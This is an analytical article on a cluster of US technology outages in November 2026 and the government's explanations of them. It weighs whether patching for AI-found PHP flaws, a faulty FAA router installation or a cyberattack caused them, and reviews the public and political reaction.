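Each of these jobs can interrupt a service. Most simply, a program often has to restart before a patch takes effect. Failures in how systems exchange data are harder to foresee. For example, a hospital might patch the server that holds its test results, turning off an old form of encryption that attackers have learned to break. The server restarts and passes all its checks. But the laboratory's blood analysers, bought in 2011, support only the old encryption, so the server rejects every result they send and doctors get no blood results, even though both machines are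 working correctly.

The hospital must now choose between turning the old encryption back on, which reopens the flaw, and having someone carry printed results upstairs until the analysers get an update. Trying the patch on a test copy of the server first might have revealed the problem, but a test copy is rarely connected to every old machine in the building, and longer testing gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

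Patching more often also gives systems more chances to break. Suppose a company updates its systems four times a year, and each round has a 1% chance of causing an outage. Its chance of at least one outage in a year is about 4%. If it instead makes a small update every working day, about 250 a year, and each one is ten times safer, the chance rises to about 22%. In return, attackers may have a day to use a known flaw instead of up to three months. And when an update breaks something, the engineers have changed little since the day before, so they can usually find the fault and undo it quickly.

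So the mechanism Clayton described is real and quite ordinary. An organisation that patches faster should therefore put more effort into staging its updates and preparing to reverse them, or its customers will notice the failures.

### The cyber director leaves

On 19 November, the day after the release, news broke that Sean Cairncross was leaving as national cyber director, the president's top adviser on cybersecurity and the coordinator of cyber policy across the government. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of his departure. Two sources told Axios that the parting was amicable. Two White House officials told Axios that Trump's new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pushed Cairncross out for lacking "strong cyber credentials", and a Fox Business correspondent's source said he had been fired. Trump later told a news conference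 that he "didn't think that person was good enough".

Cairncross's lack of credentials was already known. He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and head of a foreign-aid agency before Trump nominated him, and he had held the post since August 2025. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, gives another reason for his departure, that he had lost favour while clashing with other officials over AI security. The Senate calendar may explain the timing. Democrats had won the chamber on 3 November and would take control in January, so a Republican majority might still confirm a successor nominated straight away.

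None of these reasons involves Cairncross causing the outages or handling them badly, so his removal is weak evidence that the White House privately doubted its own account. It did come at an awkward time for an administration that claimed to be leading on cybersecurity.

It was also unclear who had taken over as cyber director. On 20 November, Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was acting director. Five days later, Arcand (2026) wrote in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* that Clayton was filling in and that Davies was the nominee for the permanent job. If Arcand is right, Clayton was now coordinating the intelligence agencies, helping to lead the Super Intelligence Force, standing in as cyber director and doing most of the explaining of the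 outages to the public.

Hours before the news about Cairncross, Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, refused to tell senators who won the 2020 election and denied that anyone attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One Republican and one Democratic senator said they would hold up his nomination.

### More disruption, more staff

On Sunday 22 November Clayton told CNN that the public should expect more disruptions and stay resilient. Camp (2026), in *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages*, puts his words "That is going to happen" in the headline. Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*, summarises his explanation as updates to AI models and computing. On 17 November he had described AI's role slightly differently, as a tool for finding flaws. He may have meant that new AI models were forcing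 organisations to update everything else, or that updates to the AI models themselves would cause trouble. The second reading would be closer to what Mullin's contact had said.

The warning was candid and probably right, since organisations had not finished patching. It also gave the administration a ready explanation for whatever failed next. A December outage with a very different cause would look like the disruption Clayton had predicted, at least until the operator identified the cause.

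Three days later, on the evening before Thanksgiving, the White House put out a second release. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated effort, at Trump's direction, to modernise federal systems. The same day a White House official gave Townhall, a conservative news site, a list of measures, which Arcand reported:

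- The government's cyber policy and operations teams would take on more experts.
- The National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council would reorganise how they handle the subject.
- CISA would drop the applicable limits on hiring, with plans for 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others.
- The Justice Department and the FBI would announce a "cyber defense initiative" the following week.

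The hiring is the most concrete item, though some of the new staff may only fill gaps left by the previous year's cuts. The fourth item follows up on Operation Winter SHIELD, the FBI's list of ten steps organisations can take against intruders.

The four measures are sensible responses to the threat of an attack, but the White House had just spent a week saying that there had been no attack and that failed upgrades had caused the outages. Failed upgrades would normally call for rules on testing updates before release, scheduling risky work for quiet hours, or supervising contractors. None of the measures deals with these directly, though more staff at CISA could help with some of them. Duffy's testimony on 2 December about watching contractors more closely came nearer to the problem the administration had described.

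### Reassurance and credit

It made sense to put the denial of an attack first, because the United States was at war with Iran and people were already claiming online that an enemy had struck. If enough Americans had believed this, they might have demanded retaliation against a country that had done nothing to the banks, or rushed to withdraw their money. Five days after the first outage, viewers needed to hear from someone who could plausibly know the cause, and Clayton was much better placed to know it than Mullin's unnamed contact. He and Rubio also agreed with the operators, who had all blamed internal technical problems and denied a cyberattack.

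The talk of patching was also useful. A person who hears only that "an upgrade failed" may conclude that companies should leave working systems alone, which would be a bad lesson when AI is helping attackers find flaws. A failed patch typically causes hours of disruption, and the engineers know what they changed. An intruder who gets in through an unpatched flaw can stay hidden for months and steal data that nobody can get back. If closing those flaws really does cause some outages, officials should say so, and Clayton was right to warn that there would be more.

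The White House then claimed credit. Security work sometimes causes unavoidable disruption, but doing it badly can also cause disruption, and the phrase "good news story" covers both. Bedford later told Congress that the ground stop began with a bad installation on a flawed line. A competent crew could have fitted the same router without grounding the country's aircraft, and travellers got no extra security from the mistake. The job was also part of a long effort to replace old wiring, so it is doubtful that "hardening" in the security sense was its main purpose.

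In a September report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also warned the administration that the FAA's latest modernisation efforts might be putting speed ahead of costs and air traffic disruptions, as ABC News noted in its report on Trump's remarks. Duffy was accusing a contractor of poor service. It is hard to see how the Department of Transportation could treat the event as a scandal while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence treated it as good news.

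The explanation in Conservative HQ's text also attributes the incidents to companies and credits America with leading the effort to harden its infrastructure. That doesn't fit the NSA, a government agency whose network had problems during the agency's own maintenance.

An account like this is also difficult to disprove. If a quiet month counts as evidence that the country's systems are secure, and a month of outages as evidence that it is securing them, then outages can't show how well the work is going. The White House could provide better evidence by publishing how many known flaws federal agencies had fixed, how long each fix took, and what share of their updates they had to reverse. Those figures would help people judge whether the country is patching well, as well as quickly.

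## How the public, commentators and Congress reacted

In the days after 12 November, officials needed to convince people that nobody had attacked the country and that someone competent was dealing with the failures. Many people on both the right and the left doubted at least one of these claims.

### Suspicions of a hidden attack

Some of the suspicion came from Trump's own side of politics. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Laura Loomer, an activist close to the president, suspected a hidden cyberattack. The failures raised suspicion because there were so many of them, they came so close together, and their targets were so important.

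The timing could be evidence against an attack as easily as for one. An attacker able to stop email, air travel, banking and an intelligence network would cause the most confusion by stopping them all on the same morning. Spreading the failures over six days would give the later targets time to look for intruders.

The number of failures is a better argument, but its strength depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Suppose that failures big enough to lead the national news happen independently, about once a month. The chance that five of them fall within some six-day stretch in a given year is roughly 1 in 1,700, and suspicion would be reasonable. If smaller failures count too, and there are 50 a year, the chance is nearly 30%.

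The November outages varied in size. Microsoft's was worldwide. United's outage delayed flights for more than 90 minutes, Backus reported, after pilots had trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight before take-off. In an ordinary month, few people who weren't flying United that day would have heard about it. Even a very unlikely cluster of failures would only suggest that they had something in common, perhaps a rush to install patches.

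Attackers do choose important systems, but people are also more likely to hear about it when those systems fail. If a chain of dental surgeries lost its booking system on the same Monday, nobody added it to the list. PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026), an article by PolitiFact's fact-checkers, attributes the habit of linking the failures partly to how human brains work and partly to how social media platforms work. The two probably reinforce each other, since people who expect another failure are more likely to notice one and share it.

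According to Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*, a comparison of news coverage, Rubio called the failures "unsettling" on 17 November while denying that they were connected or the work of an enemy. He at least acknowledged why people were worried.

A government denial does little to persuade someone who thinks the government is hiding something. The companies provided better evidence, because several of them would have had to keep the same secret. L3Harris had a particularly strong reason to disclose a hack, since Duffy was blaming the company for the ground stop and a hack would have given it an excuse.

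### A guess in unfamiliar words

Mullin's critics on the night of 16 November mostly objected to his source. Gilmour collected their posts. Brian Stelter of CNN complained that the Homeland Security secretary was "just passing along speculation" to millions of viewers. Jon Favreau, a podcast host and former speechwriter for Barack Obama, asked whether this was real life. Ryan Goodman, a law professor, wondered how anyone could feel safer after hearing the answer, and added that this wasn't a partisan matter, since Hannity looked unsettled too. The single word "Ouch" came from at least one conservative commentator, Daniel Horowitz.

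Laura Rozen, a foreign policy journalist, asked whether nobody in Mullin's own agency could have told him what happened. That was a little unfair, because Mullin had asked CISA and began his answer with its view. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu made a stronger objection: "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?" Lieu, who studied computer science, listed AI, ordinary software bugs and old equipment as possible causes. He left the contact's theory open but asked Mullin to find out what happened before choosing it.

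Megyn Kelly, a conservative broadcaster formerly at Fox News, said on her show the next day that Mullin "seems like an idiot" and that she had "zero faith" in him. Backus also reports that she thought the interview looked like a moment of honesty, but questioned whether cable news was the place for such a poorly sourced explanation. Her complaint mattered more than the jokes because she said she wanted to have faith in whoever ran such a serious agency. Former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta concluded that the administration was out of its depth, according to Raw Story.

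Mullin could have avoided some of this by checking with Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, who had said on Saturday 14 November that he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop. Two days later, in reply to a question that covered the ground stop, Mullin repeated his contact's theory without mentioning Bedford's statement.

The term "SI" made things worse. Lieu wrote that "no normal person calls it SI". The data analyst Nate Silver, using profanity, called it stupid to avoid the more legible term when trying to communicate clearly. Mullin was using the name the president had ordered, so the policy deserves most of the blame. But he could have followed the order without confusing people by saying "SI, which most people call AI". Some viewers will hear only one sentence of an interview during an emergency, and they may not understand it if it contains an unexplained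 abbreviation.

Nearly all of these critics were journalists, politicians or professional commentators, and Gilmour had picked their posts for an article about ridicule. The posts show what upset people who follow the news for a living, but they are very little evidence of what everyone else thought.

### Complaints inside the administration

Some of Mullin's colleagues also quietly criticised his AI theory and a trip he took after the ground stop, the news site Semafor reported on 18 November. *Mullin reportedly faces criticism inside administration over outages* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report for The Next Web, which had not verified it independently. The complaint about the theory is easy to believe, since Bedford had contradicted the theory in advance. But Semafor did not name the officials, who may also have been motivated by rivalries, and it is unclear how many of them there were.

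The trip was to a college football game between Louisiana State University and Texas on Saturday 14 November, the day after the ground stop. The New York Post reported that Mullin flew there on a government plane, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalism institute Poynter. Airlines were still cancelling flights that weekend, so many travellers did not reach their destinations by Saturday as planned.

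In Mullin's defence, he doesn't run the FAA, a cabinet secretary can take briefings by phone, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he missed a call or delayed a decision. The trip is harder to defend because he told Fox News on Sunday that sabotage was still possible. His department is responsible for defending civilian networks, and if he also believed on Saturday that sabotage was possible, he went to a football game while he thought air traffic control might have been attacked. If he was already almost certain that there had been no attack, he could have told the public before he left.

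### Calls for more information

Mullin's critics wanted him to say less, but others wanted to hear more from the administration. The most awkward of these for the White House was Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary and by then a Fox News contributor. Newsroom America contrasts the anxious tone of some Fox personalities with Trump's remark "It's life". Hannity, whose viewers Mullin had gone on air to reassure, described himself as "a little bit of a mini-prepper", meaning someone who stores supplies for emergencies.

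Krystal Ball and Saagar Enjeti, who host the political show Breaking Points, criticised Mullin the next day. Raw Story's *'Katrina-style event' looms after Trump admin's 'unsettling' crisis response* (2026) quotes Ball asking why he was "floating random theories" when he could be giving precise information. She wanted to know what was happening, what anyone was doing to fix it, and what people should expect soon. Those were reasonable questions, and the two kinds of critic didn't really disagree, because officials could have offered both fewer guesses and more facts.

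Some of the facts Ball wanted were available. Backus reported that by that Tuesday the FAA had stopped installing the type of router linked to the ground stop and had turned off those already in use. Passengers could understand that step, but it got much less attention than the theory of an unidentified man.

Enjeti expected worse to come. He said the country had the ingredients for a repeat of Hurricane Katrina, the 2005 disaster in which the federal government lost much of the public's trust through its slow and confused response. He thought it might come soon and that many people at the top would "lie directly to our faces". One part of the comparison fits, since the agency most blamed in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), belongs to the department Mullin now runs. But Katrina killed more than a thousand people and emptied a city, while most of the November outages ended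 within a day. Enjeti's fears were about a much bigger crisis that had not happened.

Democrats in Congress had asked for a briefing by 18 November, according to Semblen. That day, the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Mullin and the FBI's deputy director in public. Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, writes that lawmakers were furious with Trump for saying he took no responsibility for the ground stop. Tangermann also cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA officials had been telling Congress about a race to patch systems before hackers with AI could break in. If that report is right, members of Congress were hearing a more coherent account than Fox's viewers were.

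Tangermann mainly complains that the public got piecemeal information from officials who would not give their names. One of them told CNBC that the government had a "great deal of confidence" that upgrades, patches and new hardware had caused the failures. The complaint was partly out of date by the time he published, because Rubio and Clayton had made the same case under their own names the day before. An anonymous official who repeats what named officials are already saying does little harm, but readers can't tell whether five anonymous quotations come from five people or from one.

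### Commentators who found a link to AI plausible

Journalists who specialise in national security were much more receptive when a named expert connected the outages to AI. Nicole Perlroth, who wrote a well-known book about the trade in software flaws, posted an explanation on 17 November. Jennifer Griffin of Fox News called it the best she had read, and Jim Sciutto of CNN called it excellent (Griffing, 2026, *‘Must Read!’ Fox News and CNN NatSec Gurus BOTH Recommend the Same*). Brit Hume of Fox News found it "disturbing, but quite plausible".

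Perlroth argued that as AI tools reach would-be hackers, their targets have to install patches faster and with less testing, which makes the fixes more likely to "break things in unexpected, cascading ways". She said the danger is greater because programmers have spent decades layering new software on old, until almost nobody understands a whole system. She predicted a period of cascading failures, set off by attackers, bad updates or sheer complexity, and called November "just the opening chapter".

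Perlroth's explanation resembles Clayton's account more than Mullin's. She describes AI changing how attackers behave and defenders then breaking their own systems, while Mullin's contact imagined an AI program changing the code itself. Perlroth's explanation is also broader. It describes conditions that would make failures more common, but doesn't show that a hurried patch caused any particular one, and she had no more direct knowledge of the routers in Arkansas than Mullin's contact did.

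But she put her name to the argument, so readers could judge her record and check her reasoning. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) reported similar arguments from other specialists three days later, along with a warning that cyberattacks remained a danger. The ridicule on Monday night was therefore probably aimed more at where Mullin got the idea of a link to AI than at the idea itself. An official might have drawn little ridicule by saying on Fox that AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could safely patch them, and naming an engineer who thought so.

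### What the polls found

Two organisations polled Americans about the outages within ten days of the ground stop. Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters, by telephone and online, what they thought had caused the outages (*Tech Troubles*). The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed a larger sample of citizens, and YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) gives the main results.

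| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 18–19 and 22 November | 1,050 likely voters | 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were just a coincidence, 26% were not sure |
| The Economist/YouGov | 20–23 November | 1,623 US citizens | About two-thirds thought major outages had happened more often than usual lately |
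| The Economist/YouGov | 20–23 November | The same | 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried |

Rasmussen reports a margin of error of 3 points for a single figure. The margin for the gap between the two main answers is about 5 points, so sampling error does not explain the 18-point lead for a cyberattack.

The choice of answers is a bigger problem, because Rasmussen reports only a coordinated attack, a coincidence or no opinion. Someone who had listened carefully to Clayton would think that many organisations were patching at once and that some of the work had gone wrong. That isn't an attack, but "just a coincidence" doesn't describe it well either. Some of the 26% who were not sure may have held a view that Rasmussen didn't offer, and other respondents may have picked the attack because they felt the failures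 had to be connected.

Tangermann notes that hackers really had got into the websites of at least 178 organisations, from Fox News to IKEA. Rasmussen's summary of the outages mentions "over 100 websites" alongside Microsoft, Apple and the banks. A voter who knew about the hacked websites could reasonably suspect an attack on the banks as well, even though Chase had blamed a software bug.

People who told YouGov they worried about major cyberattacks didn't necessarily think one had just happened. With the country at war with Iran, many of them probably worried before November. YouGov's first result was that two-thirds of Americans had noticed an unusual number of outages, after a fortnight in which the news was full of them. That result doesn't concern the cause of the outages.

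Together, the polls suggest more suspicion than panic. If 46% suspected an attack and only 27% were very worried about attacks, at least 19% suspected one without being very worried. The two samples differ, so the exact figure means little, but a good number of people seem to have carried on as usual despite thinking that an enemy had probably attacked the United States.

### Costco and the blackout rumours

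The most widely repeated evidence of public fear came from a report by the investment firm Mizuho Securities on the supermarket chain Costco. The firm said that customers were buying generators and other emergency supplies in response to the outages, according to CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026). MATR's *Panic at the Costco* (2026), in a Montana business newsletter, adds pantry staples to the list.

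Mizuho said the trend began in late October, and KFBK News Radio's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) puts the rise in sales at that time at 11% to 12%. Microsoft's outage started about two weeks later, on 12 November. The November outages may have kept the trend going, but they can't have started it, contrary to the headlines.

The rise is also less dramatic than it sounds. If the 11% to 12% is growth over the previous year, as is usual for retail figures, most of it may be normal, since Costco's sales rose by about 8% in its 2025 financial year without any panic. Mizuho also raised its target for Costco's share price by 4.5%, from $1,100 to $1,150, but that reflects what its analysts expect the company to be worth and is little evidence of how frightened customers are.

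Sales figures don't show why people bought things either. People buy a lot of food in November for Thanksgiving, and some buy generators before winter storms. Even customers who were thinking about outages weren't necessarily panicking. FEMA, which is part of Mullin's department, has long advised households to keep several days' worth of food and water at home, so a family that bought some after watching Hannity was doing what the agency recommends.

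MATR links much of the buying to rumours of a coming blackout that spread on social media. Tangermann describes these as unsupported conspiracy theories that were spreading fast. A rumour's reach is also a poor measure of belief, because people share a claim to mock it, to ask whether it is true or to warn a relative. A poll on whether people expected a blackout, and whether they had bought anything because of it, would have been much better evidence than a supermarket's sales.

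### Whether the messaging calmed people

In the first hours of a disruption, people often can't know whether a system failed or was attacked. *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* (Brest, 2026) reports the former official's view that an outage and an attack can look the same in the moment. In the case of the ground stop, a flood of data, apparently from a new router, stopped the FAA's network on 13 November. Attackers commonly use floods of data to disable networks, so an air traffic controller would have seen the same thing in either case. Engineers had to trace the data before they could tell the difference.

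So Mullin was right to say that Friday that he couldn't rule anything out. But the same afternoon he said there was no threat to the United States, and a worried traveller could have come away believing either statement. Mullin could have reconciled the two by saying that he had seen no sign of an attack so far, that engineers were still checking, and that he would report again in the morning.

New evidence doesn't account for most of the changes in the explanations given in November, although the public should expect explanations to change as investigators learn more. Between Sunday and Tuesday, Mullin blamed the ground stop on old equipment, then on AI, then on old equipment again. The investigation hadn't shifted in that way, but he had been talking to different people.

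The tone also varied. People trying to judge how serious the situation was could draw different conclusions from Trump's shrug and Vance's cancelled conference appearance.

The best argument for Mullin's candour is that silence would have been worse, because blackout rumours were already spreading and people who hear nothing from officials will get their explanations elsewhere. Kelly, his harshest critic on the right, could see that he was being honest. The administration was also fairly consistent on the most important point. From 16 November, Mullin, Clayton, Rubio and the FBI all told the public they saw no sign of a cyberattack.

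Yet 46% of likely voters still suspected an attack after most of those statements. Without a poll from 13 or 14 November, we can't tell whether the officials lowered or raised that figure. Many Americans also distrust whatever this administration tells them, and better wording wouldn't have fixed that. But the reassurance plainly failed to reach or convince a very large number of people, and the shifting accounts of the cause probably made the steady denial of an attack harder to believe.

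The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, handles the same problem well. In the first days after a crash, its investigators usually brief reporters regularly, give the facts they have confirmed, and decline to guess at the cause. If one named official had done this every day from 13 November, Ball would have had most of the precise information she wanted, and Kelly would have had no guess to complain about.

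A daily briefing could also have included practical advice. Sean Connery, a cybersecurity expert, warned in Newsweek that scammers might exploit the bank outage by telling customers that it had affected their accounts. He advised people not to click on links in unexpected messages asking them to verify an account. Bank customers could follow that advice, though they could do nothing about an enemy state or a runaway AI program.

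## Whether AI caused the outages, and whether they were related

AI probably contributed indirectly to one of the four biggest failures, the trouble on the NSA's internal network. Researchers had used AI to find dangerous flaws in the web programming language PHP, and Clayton blamed the network's trouble on patching PHP. By early December, operators and investigators had published no evidence that AI played a part in Microsoft's outage or the ground stop, which disrupted the most people. JPMorgan Chase has explained too little about its failure for outsiders to tell whether AI was involved.

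### Five possible answers

"AI caused it" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. For each failure there are five possibilities:

- Attackers used AI to break in or to jam the system.
- Code that AI wrote, or that repaired itself, went wrong. This was the theory of Mullin's contact.
- AI found flaws, and the patches that people hurried to install broke something.
- AI put extra load on the system, or arrived as part of a new product that disrupted it.
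- AI played no part.

Several of these can be true at once, for example if an engineer asks AI to write the patch for a flaw that AI found. They also differ in how much blame AI deserves. If a gas inspector finds a cracked main and the street loses its supply for a day, the inspection caused the interruption, but the residents are better off than if she had missed the crack. Finding a software flaw is similar, whereas a program that breaks a bank's software by rewriting it has only done harm.

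### Microsoft's bug from July

A July update introduced a bug into Microsoft's software that did no noticeable damage for months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, quotes the company's first incident report: "A latent defect caused servers to become overwhelmed." In November, a shift in Teams traffic coincided with reduced server capacity, and servers began to fail one after another. According to Lacsina, in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers, which route users' requests to the right service, stopped responding.

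Failures like this spread because the remaining servers have to take on the work of those that have stopped. If ten servers are each working at 60% of capacity and four stop, the other six are at 100%, and one more failure overloads the remaining five.

Microsoft's tests missed the bug because the simulated traffic and lab hardware didn't match the conditions its servers later faced, company executive Charles Lamanna explained in Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the labs.

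Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft also ruled out a cyberattack and any involvement of AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, which contradicts the contact's theory if taken literally. The denial doesn't rule out that an engineer used AI to help write the July update, as many engineers now do. But programmers were writing bugs that passed unrealistic tests and then failed months later under the wrong traffic, as this one did after four months, long before they had AI. To blame AI for this bug, someone would need to show that AI wrote the faulty code and that a human programmer would probably have got it right.

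### The FAA's router

The FAA's trouble began on 21 October, more than three weeks before the ground stop, when an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford testified that the contractor came back on 13 November and had problems again, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). He said the technician didn't know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was stopping the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off "a firestorm" of signals that began on a backup copper line and flooded the network.

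The FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, puts the start at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. These attempts destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The rate was only 200 to 250 attempts a second, which an ordinary modern web server could handle, so the age of the FAA's equipment probably mattered as much as the number of attempts.

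By 2 December four parties had given overlapping explanations:

- Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line.
- Duffy blamed L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly, which sent data round in a loop, and for monitoring the network poorly.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made worse.
- Juniper, the router's maker, said the device had worked as the installer configured it.

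All four could be partly right. A faulty line, a forced installation, two kinds of router that didn't work together and weak monitoring would produce roughly this failure. Each party has mostly stressed the parts that others were responsible for, though Bedford also said he took full responsibility.

If the technician simply made a mistake, a more careful one can safely install the same router next time, but if the two types of router are incompatible, even a careful technician may get the same result. That is presumably why L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change. L3Harris has to convert more than 3,600 routers. By mid-November it had installed 400, of which 69 were operational, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026). The senators wanted a pause until the FAA could show better testing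 and a way to undo an installation that goes wrong.

The investigation isn't over. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls the router's installation the "preliminary root cause". ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the next day, Duffy's department asked its inspector general to examine L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation.

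None of the four explanations involves AI or a security patch. The FAA has had failures like this before. Hanson notes that a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, caused a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. The nationwide ground stop in January 2023 followed contract workers' deletion of critical files.

Apart from the role it gives AI, the contact's theory fits the ground stop fairly well, because new equipment sent old equipment more than it could handle. Yet the ground stop is the failure Mullin later said the theory didn't cover.

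### The FAA's new AI tool

People had some reason to suspect AI. On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA extended SMART, its new $875 million AI system, to the airspace of all 22 centres. Pope (2026) reported in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that the expansion went ahead although lawmakers had sought a pause in the first rollout around Washington. House Democrats had also asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit in October. They worried that SMART might invent safety-critical information and that its future users had had little say in its design.

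*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes. A team at a single site near Washington studies the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers to consider. SMART doesn't direct aircraft itself.

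The main evidence for its involvement is the timing, along with the loose resemblance between a system that needs a lot of data and a network that failed from too much. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FAA is replacing so much equipment that some new system will have arrived shortly before almost any failure.

There is much better evidence that SMART did not cause the flood. Engineers traced the flood to El Dorado, Arkansas, and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked both sites. Blocking them would not have stopped the flood if SMART had been producing it. The router installation had also failed once before, on 21 October, before SMART went nationwide. L3Harris itself blamed the routers, although it had good reason to blame somebody else's AI system.

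Duffy, Bedford and Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, also denied a link. Their denials are weaker evidence, because the system's reputation matters to all three. SMART might still have been using some of the network's capacity, leaving less room to absorb the flood. There is no sign of this, and the FAA could probably settle the question by publishing how much traffic the network carried before and after 10 November.

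### Chase's software release and the NSA's maintenance

Chase has given the least detail. Its spokesperson blamed a software bug in the bank's on-site hardware and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. Lichtenberg adds that Fox Business cited an FBI official who traced the fault to a software release Chase had rolled out earlier that Monday. A release can contain a new feature, a bug fix, a security patch or all three. Without knowing what was in this one, outsiders can't tell whether AI found a flaw that the release was meant to fix, or whether AI wrote any of it.

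The one hint comes from Clayton, who told the House Homeland Security Committee that attackers were using greater computing power to scan for flaws and that defenders needed to use it too. Matishak reports that he said several sophisticated financial institutions were already doing this. A bank that looks harder for flaws will find more of them and have more to patch. But Chase may not be one of the banks Clayton meant, and large banks release new software all the time for ordinary reasons.

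The NSA outage is the only one of the four that an official has tied to patching particular software. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, repeated Clayton's claim of a link to PHP on 20 November. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. The timing fits Clayton's account, since PHP's developers had issued emergency patches less than four weeks before the outage became public, and one of Matishak's sources said the network had been unstable for weeks. Clayton may have meant some other PHP update, but the emergency patches were the obvious reason to work on PHP that autumn.

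The table compares the four failures with the five possibilities. Too little detail is public about the smaller failures at United and Apple to test them in the same way.

| Failure | Attackers used AI | AI-written or self-repairing code failed | A patch for an AI-found flaw broke something | AI added load or was part of a new rollout | AI played no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No sign of an attack | Microsoft denies that AI agents were involved; unknown who or what wrote the July code | No sign | Microsoft denies that AI agents were involved | Best fit |
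| FAA | No sign of an attack | No sign; a technician forced the change | No; the router was part of a modernisation programme | SMART was new, but the flood came from elsewhere | Best fit |
| Chase | No sign of an attack | Unknown | Unknown; the purpose of the release is not public | No sign | Possible |
| NSA | No sign of an attack | No sign | Likely, because Clayton blamed PHP patching | No sign | Unlikely, if Clayton is right |

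"No sign" has the most support in the first column, because the FBI and the intelligence agencies looked for attackers. No outside body is known to have checked who or what wrote the code at Microsoft or Chase.

### How an AI-found flaw leads to an outage

The PHP flaws illustrate the process well, partly because so many organisations had to deal with them in the same few days. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and that an estimated 70% of websites use PHP.

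AI can read all of a large program repeatedly, while a human auditor may need weeks to read it and will get tired. AI can therefore find flaws in quick succession that had gone unnoticed for years.

Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the developers privately, so that a patch is ready before attackers learn of it, but word of the PHP flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This is the clearest known case of AI-found flaws disrupting services, though neither an attack nor a bad patch caused the disruption. It happened about three weeks before the November outages.

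Releasing a patch increases the danger for everyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what the developers fixed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (October 2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass attacks by then, but it would have been unwise for anyone running a website to wait for them before patching.

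Organisations in a hurry cut their testing short. After the November outages, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make downtime more likely (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

Some failures happen where old and new parts meet. A hypothetical county runs its building-permit website on PHP 7.4, which stopped getting security fixes in 2022. The emergency patch exists only for newer versions, so the county has to move to PHP 8, which it does over a weekend. The website comes back, but a script from 2009 that sends each day's approved permits to the building inspectors overnight calls a function that PHP 8 no longer has. On Monday the inspectors have no list of visits. The county had allowed two days for testing, and two weeks would probably have caught the problem.

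An organisation that has put off upgrades for years may therefore have to do several years' worth during an emergency. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. Clayton made a similar point at the hearing when he observed that the committee room had equipment from several decades, some of it "a combination of decades".

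### What members of Congress said

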